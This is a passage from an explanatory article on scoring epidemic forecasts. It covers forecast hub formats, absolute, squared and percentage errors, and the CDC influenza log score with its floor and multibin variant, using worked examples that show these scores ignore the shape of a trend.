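# How epidemic forecasts are scored, and why the standard scores miss the shape of a trend

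## What an epidemic forecast states, and what a trend shape is

Epidemic forecasting uses surveillance data to predict how much illness a disease will cause over the coming weeks. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, coordinates most of this work. CDC began an annual influenza forecasting competition, now called FluSight, in 2013, and launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in April 2020. A forecast hub collects forecasts from many teams in one format, scores them and combines them into a joint forecast, called the ensemble. By May 2022 the COVID-19 hub held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*). RespiCast, a European counterpart, collects forecasts one to four weeks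 ahead for 26 countries (*Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators*, 2026).

Hubs judge these forecasts with a few scores, most of which compare one week's prediction with that week's count. A week-by-week comparison can miss what many readers want to know about the whole curve, such as whether it is about to rise or when it will change direction.

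*Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations* (Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle, 2026) distinguishes short-term forecasts from nowcasts, which correct recent counts for late reports, and from scenario projections, which describe what would follow under stated assumptions. Scenario projections can't always be scored, because their assumptions may never come true. A forecast doesn't depend on such assumptions, so it can be scored against the data that arrive later.

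### What a hub asks for

A team submits predictions for a list of targets. A target is one quantity in one place and one week, such as hospital admissions in Ohio in the second week of January. FluSight first used the percentage of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness, then switched to hospital admissions with the 2021/22 season (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Flusion*). CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026* puts weekly laboratory-confirmed admissions first, for the nation, every state, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. Teams could also predict influenza's share of emergency department visits, the category of change in admissions (from "large decrease" to "large increase"), and the week and height of the season's peak.

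The horizon is how many weeks ahead of the forecast date a predicted value lies. Hubs usually ask for about four weeks, but they number them differently. In its earlier years, FluSight counted from the latest published data, which were already old, so a "1 week ahead" forecast was for the previous week and a "2 weeks ahead" forecast was for the current one (Lutz, Huynh and colleagues, 2019, *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*). FluSight now numbers the weeks 0 to 3, with 0 as the current week. The German system of Wolffram and colleagues numbers the same span 1 to 4.

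Late reporting also affects the starting point of the curve. In the German data, the first release includes only about 75% of the hospitalizations in the final count. The newest points are therefore too low, and a growing epidemic can look as if it has begun to decline.

Predictions come in four formats. One is the point forecast, a single number with no measure of uncertainty, usually the mean or median of a model's output.

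A binned forecast gives a probability to each of a fixed list of ranges or categories. In an example from Lutz and colleagues, a team forecasts the week a season will peak, giving 10% to week 1, 70% to week 2 and 20% to week 3. These add up to 100%, so the forecast rules out every other week. Bins work when everybody can agree on them beforehand. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that COVID-19 counts differed so much between places and over time that a common set of bins was hardly practical.

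The COVID-19 hub collected quantile forecasts. A quantile forecast lists values, each with a stated probability that the outcome will be at or below it. For deaths and hospitalizations, teams could give 23 values, at probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. The middle value is the median, and the other 22 form the bounds of 11 prediction intervals. For example, the values at 0.025 and 0.975 bound the 95% interval, which should contain the outcome 95 times in 100. The format works for a county with three cases and for a nation with a million.

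Cramer and colleagues note that quantiles preserve no information about correlation between outcomes, which matters for trends. Suppose a team gives admissions an even chance of being 120 or 180 in each of two successive weeks. The chance that admissions rise from the first week to the second depends on how the weeks are related, even though the quantiles stay the same. It is zero if the two weeks always match, one in four if they are independent, and one in two if they always differ.

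A path forecast keeps the link between weeks. It is a large set of simulated paths, each describing one possible future with a value for every week. FluSight accepted paths as an optional pilot in 2025-26, with exactly 100 for each location and date and a shared label for values from the same path. CDC asked teams not to build paths by drawing each week's value separately from their quantiles, because that would lose the link between weeks.

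### How many beds, and which way is it going?

Some users need to know the burden, meaning how many patients will come. CDC's *Behind the Model*, an explainer on the COVID-19 hub, lists surge staffing, buying supplies and timing elective procedures among the uses of admission forecasts, and all three depend on the burden. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital bed need on a day when the need turns out to be 190. A planner who prepared for the pessimistic end of each forecast, its 95% quantile, would have had 118 beds ready under one and 128 under the other. Both fall well short, but the forecast that led to 128 was arguably more useful, and whether the curve was rising or falling at the time doesn't matter for this purpose.

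Other users need to know the direction of the trend. CDC says its influenza forecasting is meant to anticipate changes in activity. Srivastava, Singh and Lee (2022), in *Shape-based Evaluation of Epidemic Forecasts*, point out that the general public may want to know whether a surge is coming and when cases will turn around. For *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 143 people, most of them involved in COVID-19 policy discussions, and interviewed 13. One interviewee at an international organization described telling superiors in very general terms that cases in a region were rising quickly or were stable. National and local officials wanted both size and timing. In Iceland, projected curves helped to justify a rapid expansion of intensive care, and in Madagascar, daily forecasts guided where ambulances went. Of those who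 answered the question on metrics, 64% said the epidemic peak was commonly communicated. This percentage is a rough guide, because the respondents were a convenience sample recalling events from some years earlier. The peak also involves both burden (its height) and trend (its date).

A published forecast often gives both the number of admissions and the direction of change, with very different precision. In mid-November 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) predicted that national admissions would likely increase, with between 8,300 and 34,400 in the week ending November 28. The direction is fairly definite, but the top of the range is four times the bottom. A month earlier, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) put admissions for the week ending October 24 at about 3,600, with an interval from 2,500 to 5,800. It noted that the median suggested a decrease from 3,800,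 though the interval extends well above that number. Both pages warn that ensembles "may not reliably predict rapid changes in disease trends", which is when a reader would most want to know the direction.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Bracher and colleagues describe the aim as honest forecasting.

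Take a question with two outcomes, surge or no surge next month, and a team that believes the chance of a surge is 0.7. It reports some probability q. Let the penalty be the squared distance between q and what happens, counting a surge as 1 and no surge as 0. The penalty the team expects is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

and this is smallest at q = 0.7, the team's real belief. Claiming certainty (q = 1) raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30. Hedging at q = 0.5 raises it to 0.25.

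Now drop the square and use the plain distance. The expected penalty becomes

0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.7 − 0.4q

which keeps falling until q reaches 1. The honest team expects 0.42 and the team that feigns certainty expects 0.30. A hub that used this rule would be paying its forecasters to exaggerate.

A proper scoring rule encourages a team to report its true beliefs only about the quantities being scored. If a hub scores each week separately, the way a team links the weeks doesn't affect its score, so the three sets of beliefs about 120 and 180 admissions would all score the same.

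### Two senses of trend shape

Trend shape is the pattern of rises, falls and turns in a curve over several weeks, regardless of the curve's level and vertical scale. It can be defined strictly or more loosely, and a forecast can get the shape right under one definition but not the other.

Strictly, shape is the pattern that survives when someone slides a curve up or down and stretches or squeezes it vertically. Curve x has the same pattern as curve y if

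x = a × y + b, with a greater than 0

for a single pair of numbers a and b that holds in every week. Srivastava and colleagues start from this requirement. The easiest check is to look at the steps from week to week. The shift b cancels out of every step and a multiplies all of them alike, so two curves share a pattern when their steps stand in the same proportions. The factor has to be positive, since a negative one would turn a surge into a collapse.

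The definition works poorly for flat curves. A perfectly flat line has no steps to compare. A nearly flat one is a bigger problem, because 100, 101, 102, 103 has the same shape under the definition as 100, 200, 300, 400, though a hospital would respond to them differently. Srivastava and colleagues therefore make "flat" an exception that depends on scale. Someone then has to decide how small a change counts as flat. The definition also doesn't preserve growth rates. An increase from 120 to 150 is 25% growth, but adding 1,000 to both numbers reduces the growth to under 3% without changing the shape.

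In the looser sense, shape is a set of features that a reader could name: the curve's direction, any turning point, and the timing of events such as the peak. FluSight's categories of change are one such feature, and they also need a threshold. CDC counts any difference of fewer than 10 admissions as stable. Curves with the same strict pattern rise and fall in the same weeks and peak in the same week, although a threshold may still put a small rise and a large one in different categories. Curves that share these features can still differ in their strict pattern, because two curves can both rise for four weeks and bend quite differently.

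Forecasts can do well week by week and still miss features of the trend, such as peaks. In the German season that Wolffram and colleagues studied, the 95% intervals for total hospitalizations contained the outcome about as often as they should, mostly between 90% and 95% of the time. Yet the models struggled to capture the season's unusual double peak. Their intervals were also rather wide around the peak weeks, and a wide interval can contain the outcome even when the model fails to predict the turn.

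### Four forecasts of one rising wave

Suppose a state has just recorded 100 hospital admissions in a week, and this count won't be revised. Admissions over the next four weeks will be 120, 150, 190 and 240. Four teams have each submitted a point forecast for each of those weeks.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 120 | 150 | 190 | 240 | 700 |
| Flat | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
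| Overshoot | 150 | 225 | 340 | 500 | 1,215 |
| Parallel | 144 | 180 | 228 | 288 | 840 |
| Zigzag | 144 | 125 | 228 | 200 | 697 |

The real wave is speeding up. Admissions grow by 20, then 30, 40 and 50, with no turn inside the four weeks.

The flat forecast repeats the last observed value. The COVID-19 hub compares other models against a baseline whose point forecast does the same. Someone looking at this curve would expect no change over the month. A hospital that staffed for it would be ready for 100 patients in week 4 and receive 240.

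Overshoot grows by about 50% every week, when the true rate is between 20% and 27%. A reader would correctly conclude that a surge is under way and that no turn is near, but would prepare for more than twice as many patients in week 4 as actually come. All the features are right, and the strict pattern is close but not exact. Between the predicted weeks the curve rises by 75, 115 and 160, against true rises of 30, 40 and 50, so it bends upward somewhat more sharply. Srivastava and colleagues use a pair much like Flat and Overshoot to argue for scoring shape.

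Parallel is 1.2 times the true value in every week, so on a logarithmic axis the two curves would stay a constant distance apart. Its steps of 36, 48 and 60 are also 1.2 times the true steps, so it matches the observed pattern exactly over these four weeks. A reader planning from it would expect the right pattern of growth but prepare more beds than needed. The match depends on where the comparison begins. If the curve includes the last observed value of 100, Parallel opens with a jump of 44 followed by a smaller step of 36, and its steps are no longer proportional to the true ones.

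Zigzag is 1.2 times the true value in weeks 1 and 3 and the true value divided by 1.2 in weeks 2 and 4. Its total of 697 is almost exactly right, so it is the best of the four forecasts for a manager ordering a month's supplies. But it gets the shape of the epidemic wrong, because it shows admissions peaking in week 1, falling, peaking again in week 3 and then declining, while actual admissions rise throughout. Each of its values is off by the same factor as Parallel's value for the same week, so any difference between their scores must come from how a measure treats errors above and below the truth, or from how it treats the weeks together.

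## Errors of single-number forecasts: absolute, squared and percentage measures

The simplest scores compare one predicted number with one observed count. Each converts the error for a single week into a positive number and averages the results over many weeks and places. The scores differ in how they convert the error, and the choice of score affects which model ranks first and which number a forecaster should report to score best.

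### Errors in the units of the count

Let y be the outcome for one week and place, x the point forecast for it, and n the number of such pairs. The mean absolute error (MAE) is

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |y − x|

where Σ means adding up over all n pairs and the bars drop any minus sign. An MAE of 35 means that the forecasts missed by 35 admissions on average. The measure is 0 for a perfect forecast, has no upper limit, and works without trouble when the outcome is zero.

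The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each miss before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMSE = √( (1/n) × Σ (y − x)² )

The root mean squared error (RMSE) has the same unit and range as the mean absolute error (MAE), but it gives large misses more weight. If a forecast misses by 10 in each of four weeks, both measures equal 10. If it misses by 40 in one week and is exact in the other three, the MAE is still 10 but the RMSE is 20.

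Mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) can rank models differently because RMSE gives more weight to large misses, which tend to come near epidemic peaks. Chae, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents*, forecast weekly hospital visits for hand, foot and mouth disease in the Chinese city of Lishui. TimesFM, a model pretrained on many kinds of time series, had the lowest MAE, at 3.97 visits against 4.12 for a system built on the language model Qwen3. But the Qwen3 system had the lower RMSE, at 5.69 against 5.93. Both gaps are small. The test covered only 33 weeks, and the Qwen3 system's MAE had a standard deviation of 0.31 between repeated runs on the same data.

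### Percentage errors and small counts

A miss of 35 admissions is large for a small state and trivial for a big one. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) adjusts for this by dividing each miss by the outcome:

MAPE = (100/n) × Σ |y − x| / y

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is a percentage, so it is easy to explain and to compare between places. But a forecast that is too low can never miss by more than 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a review of evaluation methods, points out that a flat forecast of zero therefore always has a MAPE of 100% and beats any model with a higher one. A model that predicted a surge but put cases at two and a half times the actual number each week would have a MAPE of 150%, which is worse than the score for forecasting zero.

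Small counts make percentage errors unstable. Predicting 4 cases when 1 occurs is an error of 300%, while predicting 403 when 400 occur is an error of less than 1%. When the outcome is zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no value. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared forecasting methods on eight kinds of simulated series. In one kind, every series contained a zero, so MAPE couldn't score any of them, and the comparison lost the kind on which the error measures disagreed most. Disease data also contain many zeros, between waves and outside the season.

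MAPE also changes if the forecast and the outcome trade places. An outcome of 150 and a forecast of 100 give an error of 33%, but an outcome of 100 and a forecast of 150 give 50%. The symmetric MAPE removes this difference by dividing by the mean of the two numbers:

symmetric MAPE = (1/n) × Σ |y − x| / ((y + x)/2)

This is the version used here, and for counts it is also the one in Srivastava and colleagues' paper on shape. The statistician Rob Hyndman describes several others in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on the blog Hyndsight. J. Scott Armstrong proposed an "adjusted MAPE" in 1985, with a factor of 100 and no absolute value in the denominator, so it can be negative if the data are. Benito Flores published a version half that size in 1986. Spyros Makridakis put the whole denominator inside absolute value bars in 1993, and Chen and Yang took the absolute value of each number separately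 in 2004. For counts, which can't be negative, these differ only by a constant factor. The version used here omits the factor of 100 and runs from 0 to 2, so a value of 0.18 in this section would appear as 18% in many papers.

Despite its name, the symmetric percentage error is larger for a forecast that is too low than for one that is too high by the same amount. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 90 has an error of 0.105 and a forecast of 110 has an error of 0.095. Forecasts that are off by the same factor do get the same error, so half the true value and twice the true value both give 0.67. The measure therefore behaves much like an error of log-transformed counts, except that it levels off near 2 when the miss is very large.

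Zeros remain a problem. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, notes that when the outcome is zero, the error is 2 for any nonzero forecast. If no cases occur, teams that predicted one case and a thousand cases both get this worst possible score. If a team correctly predicts zero, the formula divides zero by zero.

### Scaling by the past

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed a different way to remove the scale. Their mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the MAE by the average size of past weekly changes:

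MASE = MAE / D, where D = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| over the T weeks of past data

D is the average error from predicting that each past week's value would equal the previous week's. MASE has no unit and no upper limit. A value below 1 means that the forecast did better than this simple method did on the past data. A zero in the series doesn't make MASE undefined, because D is zero only if the past values never changed.

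This comparison puts forecasts several weeks ahead at a disadvantage because D measures errors one week ahead. If admissions in the example state have changed by 10 a week on average, the Parallel forecast's MAE of 35 becomes a MASE of 3.5. Much of that large error comes from comparing a four-week forecast in a fast-growing wave with one-week errors from quieter times.

MASE can also take extreme values when a series hardly changes before the test period, because D is then tiny. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports MASE averaged over 21 series of dengue cases from Taiwan. At the shortest horizon, TimesFM scored 0.15 and N-BEATS, a neural network, scored 4,175, probably because some of these series had hardly changed. An average that includes such extreme values is a poor measure of typical performance.

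### The best number to report

A forecaster who is unsure about next week must still report one number, and the best choice depends on the error measure. Suppose a state had 150 admissions last week, and she thinks that 50, 100, 150, 200 and 500 are equally likely next week. The table gives her expected error for three numbers she could report.

| Number reported | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | Symmetric MAPE |
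|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (a fall) | 120 | 187 | 53% | 0.61 |
| 150 (no change) | 110 | 166 | 69% | 0.55 |
| 200 (a rise) | 120 | 158 | 99% | 0.60 |

MAE is lowest when the forecast is 150, the median. If the forecaster raises her forecast by one admission, the error grows by 1 whenever the outcome is lower and shrinks by 1 whenever it is higher. Raising the forecast therefore reduces MAE until the outcome is as likely to fall below it as above it.

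The expected squared error of a forecast x is the variance of the outcomes plus (x − mean)², so it is lowest when x equals the mean, 200. The small chance of 500 admissions pulls the mean well above the median.

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is lowest for a forecast of 100, which is neither the median nor the mean. MAPE divides each miss by the outcome, so a miss of a given size counts ten times as much when the outcome is 50 as when it is 500. The forecast that minimizes expected MAPE is therefore a weighted median, in which each outcome's probability is divided by the outcome. Gneiting (2009) calls this a median of order −1 in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. It is below the ordinary median and has no meaning that a hospital manager could use.

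The forecaster has the same beliefs in every row, but to score best she should predict a fall under MAPE, no change under MAE and a rise under RMSE. The trend in her point forecast therefore partly reflects the scoring rule.

Gneiting used 100,000 simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price to test how misleading error measures can be. A "statistician" knew how the prices were generated and reported the true mean each time. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and a percentage error about one-eighteenth of the statistician's.

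The instructions were partly at fault, since nobody had told the statistician which measure would apply. The true median was about 0.455 times the mean, and reporting it would have cut her absolute error to 0.86, well below the pessimist's. Gneiting concludes that organisers should either announce the measure in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the median. This advice doesn't help much with MAPE, because the best report under percentage error in the simulation was a number as close to zero as possible. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* finds that two large families of such measures can reward forecasters for being too pessimistic or too optimistic.

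### Why the US programmes used absolute error

The CDC prefers MAE for point forecasts, according to Srivastava and colleagues. Independent evaluations of COVID-19 forecasts also commonly used it. *The EpiBench Platform to Propel AI/ML-based Epidemic Forecasting* (Srivastava, Xu and Prasanna, 2021) used it as the only measure for forecasts of cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead.

Bracher and colleagues argued for absolute error when they described how the COVID-19 hub would score point forecasts, following FluSight's practice. Two of them worked at the university that ran the hub, but they state that their paper doesn't represent CDC's official views. With absolute error, teams can be told clearly to report the median. Absolute error is also on the same scale as the weighted interval score, which generalises it to forecasts with intervals.

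An MAE averaged over the country depends mostly on large states and busy weeks, while a percentage error would give every state equal weight. Bracher and colleagues also argue that larger numbers should weigh more. If the forecasts are 200 deaths in one state and 2 in another, and the actual counts are 400 and 4, MAPE is 50% for both. The absolute errors are 200 and 2, so the first state accounts for 99% of the total.

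Others see this as a weakness. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* holds that MAE makes sense only when all the series have the same scale. Businesses have long liked percentage errors. In three surveys that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error. Hyndman sees little point in symmetric MAPE, but is content with ordinary MAPE where it makes sense and otherwise recommends MASE.

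Bracher and colleagues have the better argument if the purpose is to plan for burden, because 200 unexpected deaths require more beds and staff than 2. A rise from 2 to 4 deaths may also be chance, while a rise from 200 to 400 almost certainly isn't. Their case is weaker if the purpose is to judge whether a model can predict growth. Suppose the two states had 200 and 2 deaths the week before. Both forecasts then predicted no change and missed a doubling, but the second failure would add little to an MAE for the country. MAPE would count both failures equally, but a forecast that predicted a rise to 600 deaths where 400 occurred would have the same 50% error.

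### The four forecasts scored

In the example from the first section, admissions rise from 100 to 120, 150, 190 and 240. The flat forecast misses by 20, 50, 90 and 140, so its MAE is the average of these, 75. The same arithmetic for the other forecasts and measures gives this table.

| | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | Symmetric MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 75 | 87.5 | 38.9% | 0.51 |
| Overshoot | 128.75 | 155.4 | 65.6% | 0.47 |
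| Parallel | 35 | 36.1 | 20.0% | 0.18 |
| Zigzag | 31.75 | 32.6 | 18.3% | 0.18 |

MASE would rank the forecasts exactly as MAE does, because it divides all four by the same D.

On the first three measures, Flat beats Overshoot by a wide margin, although only Overshoot shows a surge. Srivastava and colleagues warn about this result. The ranking is defensible on numerical error alone, since Overshoot is 260 admissions too high in week 4 and Flat is 140 too low. But the three measures don't account for whether a shortage of beds is worse than a surplus, and they give no credit for warning of the wave.

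Symmetric MAPE reverses the ranking because it depends only on the ratio between forecast and outcome. In week 1, Flat is closer to the truth. In week 2 the two forecasts tie, because 225 is 1.5 times the outcome and 100 is the outcome divided by 1.5. In weeks 3 and 4, Overshoot is closer in ratio. By week 4 it is about 2.1 times too high, while Flat is 2.4 times too low. The score does not reward Overshoot for predicting a surge. A forecast of 96, 100, 106 and 115 would have the same symmetric MAPE, since each of its values is too low by the factor by which Overshoot's is too high, yet it barely rises above the last observed value of 100.

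Zigzag scores better than Parallel on MAE, RMSE and MAPE, even though Parallel has the right pattern and Zigzag has false peaks. They differ only in weeks 2 and 4, where Parallel is the outcome multiplied by 1.2 and Zigzag is the outcome divided by 1.2. Dividing changes a number less than multiplying does. For an outcome of 150, multiplying gives 180, an error of 30, while dividing gives 125, an error of 25. Symmetric MAPE depends only on the ratio of the larger number to the smaller, so both forecasts score 2/11, or about 0.18.

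Bracher and colleagues suggest averaging scores separately for each horizon to see how accuracy declines further ahead. Here that would only strengthen the wrong impression, because Zigzag's absolute error is no larger than Parallel's at any horizon.

### Why order and sign drop out

Zigzag's lead over Parallel depends on the numbers chosen, but the blindness behind it is general. Gneiting writes the average score as

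(1/n) × Σ S(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where S is the penalty for one forecast and one outcome. MAE, MAPE and symmetric MAPE all have this form. RMSE is the square root of such an average, and MASE is one divided by a constant. Each term contains a single week. The predicted change from week 1 to week 2, x₂ − x₁, never appears in the sum, and neither does any other comparison between weeks. Shuffling the weeks, with each forecast kept beside its outcome, leaves every one of these measures unchanged. A different penalty S wouldn't help, as long as it sees one week's value at a time. (The weekly changes in MASE all come from past data, so they carry no information about the predicted curve.)

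MAE and RMSE do not depend on the order of the errors. Zigzag is 24 too high, 25 too low, 38 too high and 40 too low. A second forecast with the same four errors in a different order (25 too low, 40 too low, 24 too high and 38 too high) has the same MAE and RMSE. It predicts 95, 110, 214 and 278, so it dips slightly at first and then climbs every week, with no false peak.

MAE, RMSE and MAPE also ignore the sign of each error. Parallel is too high by 24, 30, 38 and 48. If its second and fourth errors were negative instead, the forecast would be 144, 120, 228 and 192, which goes up and down like Zigzag. Its MAE would still be 35, its RMSE 36.1 and its MAPE 20%. All 16 combinations of signs for these four errors give the same three scores. Symmetric MAPE has a similar problem, because multiplying an observed value by a factor gives the same error as dividing by it.

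Keeping the sign of each error helps only a little. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* recommends the mean error, the average of y − x, to show whether a model is consistently too high or too low. The mean error is 75 for Flat, −128.75 for Overshoot and −35 for Parallel, which correctly shows the direction of each bias. For Zigzag it is 0.75, because the errors almost cancel. Comparing this with Zigzag's MAE of 31.75 shows that some errors were positive and others negative, but not in which weeks. The reordered forecast that climbs to 278 also has a mean error of 0.75.

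If its errors are small enough, a forecast must follow the shape of the trend. To miss the first rise in the example, from 100 to 120, a forecast has to be at least 20 too low in week 1, which makes its four-week MAE at least 5. Missing any later rise takes larger errors, so a forecast with an MAE below 5 must rise every week. The best of the four forecasts has an MAE above 30, and a forecast with errors that large can have almost any shape.

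### Still standard in 2026

Benchmarks for new models still use these measures. In EpiCastBench, Panja and colleagues compare 15 models by MAE, RMSE, symmetric MAPE and MASE on 40 datasets covering eight diseases, from measles in the 1940s to COVID-19. They left out symmetric MAPE for one dengue dataset, and MASE at the longer horizons for COVID-19 in Chile and Canada, because the many zeros made the values unstable.

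TimesFM and Chronos-2, another pretrained model, had the lowest typical errors, and the pattern was similar on all four measures. The model that repeats the last observed value had the highest median errors at every horizon. A flat line can beat a forecast that exaggerates a surge, as in the example, but it seldom does well over many datasets and outbreaks. So a low average error is some evidence that a model follows changes in the data.

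These scores are weaker evidence that the model gets turning points right. Panja and colleagues include long forecasts, 12 weeks ahead for weekly data, to capture an epidemic's overall trajectory, but they score them with four measures that would give the same result if the 12 weeks came in any other order. The gaps they hope to fill later include links between regions and forecasts with uncertainty estimates, but not the shape of the predicted curve.

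## The log score and its floor in the CDC influenza challenges, 2013 to 2020

Absolute and percentage errors use one number per week, so they don't show whether a team is almost certain of its forecast or guessing. From the 2014/15 season to 2019/20, CDC asked teams in its influenza challenges for probabilities and scored them by the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened.

### From a judging panel to bins

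The first challenge, in 2013/14, did not use the log score. Teams predicted features of the whole season, such as when it would start and how high it would peak, and three reviewers marked them out of 100. A forecast counted as accurate if it came within one week or one percentage point of the truth (Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues, 2016, *Results from the centers for disease control and prevention's predict the 2013–2014*). A team's confidence in its forecast therefore didn't affect whether it counted as accurate. Teams also expressed their confidence in different ways, which made their forecasts hard to compare.

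According to *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019), CDC then standardised the forecast format, required probabilities and made the evaluation fully quantitative. For the weekly targets, teams assigned probabilities to bins, or ranges, of the percentage of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness (fever with a cough or sore throat), weighted by state population.

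The bins were one percentage point wide in 2014/15 and half a point wide in 2015/16. CDC later narrowed them to 0.1 point (Bracher 2021, *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight*), so that one bin runs from 3.4% up to, but not including, 3.5%. The range from 0% to 13% takes 130 bins, plus one for anything higher. A team that expects about 3.5% next week might give a probability of 0.14 to the bin starting at 3.5%, 0.12 to each bin beside it and 0.08 to each of the next two, and spread the remaining 0.46 further out.

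### The log score and the skill scale

If i is the bin that contains the outcome and pᵢ is the probability the team gave it, the log score is

S = ln(pᵢ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Higher is better, and a perfect score is 0, for a team that gave the right bin a probability of 1. If the outcome is 3.4%, the team above gets ln(0.12) = −2.12. A probability of 0.5 scores −0.69, 0.1 scores −2.30 and 0.01 scores −4.61. Halving the probability always costs 0.69, whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.002 to 0.001.

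The log score is proper. Take the team from the first section that believes the chance of a surge is 0.7. If it reports q, it expects

0.7 × ln(q) + 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 0.7, where it equals −0.61. Reporting 0.9 lowers the expected score to −0.76, and hedging at 0.5 lowers it to −0.69.

CDC averaged the log scores over weeks, places and targets, then turned the average back into a number between 0 and 1, called the forecast skill:

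skill = exp( (1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ) )

Forecast skill is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a team gave to the observed outcomes, so one bad forecast lowers it sharply. A team that gave the right bins probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 has an ordinary average of 0.26 but a skill of 0.10.

Skill depends on how wide a range of values counts as correct. In 2015/16, the median team's skill for national forecasts was 0.66 at the shortest horizon and 0.29 at the longest. These scores counted the probability teams gave to three half-point bins, a window of 1.5 points. When McGowan and colleagues rescored the same forecasts by the previous year's rule, with a one-point window, the medians fell to 0.34 and 0.16, so the new rule had nearly doubled the published skill. The 2014/15 teams scored only 0.14 and 0.10 under the old rule, so forecasting had also improved, or perhaps the 2015/16 season was easier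 to forecast.

### Why the score needed a floor

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if a team gave no probability to the bin where an outcome landed, its average for the whole season would be minus infinity, however good its other forecasts were. CDC therefore set a floor at −10, which corresponds to a probability of exp(−10), or about 0.000045. Even with the floor, if a team has twenty scores of −1, changing one of them to −10 lowers its average from −1 to −1.45 and its skill from 0.37 to 0.23.

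CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, a page of rules that match those of 2015/16, sets the score to −10 when the probability is zero. Taken literally, this would give a team −11.5 for a probability of 0.00001 but a better score, −10, for ruling the outcome out. McGowan and colleagues describe a rule that avoids this problem by raising every score below −10 to −10.

CDC also scored each missing forecast as −10, so a low skill could result from missing forecasts as well as inaccurate ones. In 2015/16, the national evaluation of weekly forecasts ran for 19 weeks, and one model missed the first five. Those five scores of −10 would have kept its skill to at most 0.07 even if its other 14 forecasts had been perfect. Its published skill at the shortest horizon was 0.061, which implies a skill of about 0.8 in the weeks when it submitted forecasts, above the median of 0.66.

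Bracher and colleagues point out that the floor also makes the log score improper. Suppose a forecaster believes that each of 100 unlikely bins has a probability of 0.00004. If the outcome falls in one of them, her honest report would score ln(0.00004) = −10.13, which the floor raises to −10. A report of zero also scores −10. She therefore loses nothing by setting all 100 bins to zero and moving their total probability of 0.004 to the likely bins. If she divides it among them in proportion to their probabilities, her score rises by 0.004 whenever one of them occurs.

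The incentive to report zero also applies to probabilities slightly above the floor. Suppose a forecaster thinks a bin has a probability of 0.0001. Reporting zero lowers her score from −9.21 to −10 if that bin occurs, which reduces her expected score by about 0.00008. Moving the 0.0001 to the other bins raises her expected score by about 0.0001, so she gains overall. By the same arithmetic, she gains by reporting zero for any bin with a probability below exp(−9), or about 0.00012.

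These gains are far too small to decide a contest. But forecasters still have reason to set some bins to zero, including those for extreme outcomes, so a zero in a submitted forecast doesn't necessarily mean the team thought a very large wave was impossible.

### Counting the neighbouring bins

A small revision to the surveillance data can move the outcome into the next bin. From 2015/16, CDC therefore also gave credit for probability in nearby bins. In CDC's example, a team assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to the flu season starting in each of three successive weeks, and it starts in the second. The ordinary log score would be ln(0.3) = −1.20, and adding the two neighbouring weeks raises it to ln(0.6) = −0.51.

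The general form is the multibin log score,

multibin score = ln( pᵢ₋d + … + pᵢ + … + pᵢ₊d )

where d is the number of bins counted on each side of the right one. With bins of 0.1 point, CDC set d at 5 for the illness percentage, so 11 bins counted. For targets measured in weeks, it set d at 1. The multibin score lasted until the 2018/19 season, and CDC went back to the ordinary log score, still with the floor, for 2019/20.

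| Season | Bins for the illness percentage | What counted as right | Width of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | None (single numbers) | Within 1 point of the outcome | 2 points |
| 2014/15 | 1 point | The correct bin | 1 point |
| 2015/16 | 0.5 point | The correct bin and one on each side | 1.5 points |
| 2016/17 to 2018/19 | 0.1 point | The correct bin and five on each side | 1.1 points |
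| 2019/20 | 0.1 point | The correct bin | 0.1 point |

Scores from different rows aren't comparable. A forecast that spreads a probability of 0.5 evenly over a one-point range containing the outcome scores ln(0.5) = −0.69 if the range is one bin, but ln(0.05) = −3.00 if the range is divided into ten equal bins.

### Bracher's objection and the reply

In a 2019 letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Bracher argued that the multibin score is improper and rewards teams for claiming too much certainty. The extended note gives the proof and several examples based on the season's peak week, for which d is 1.

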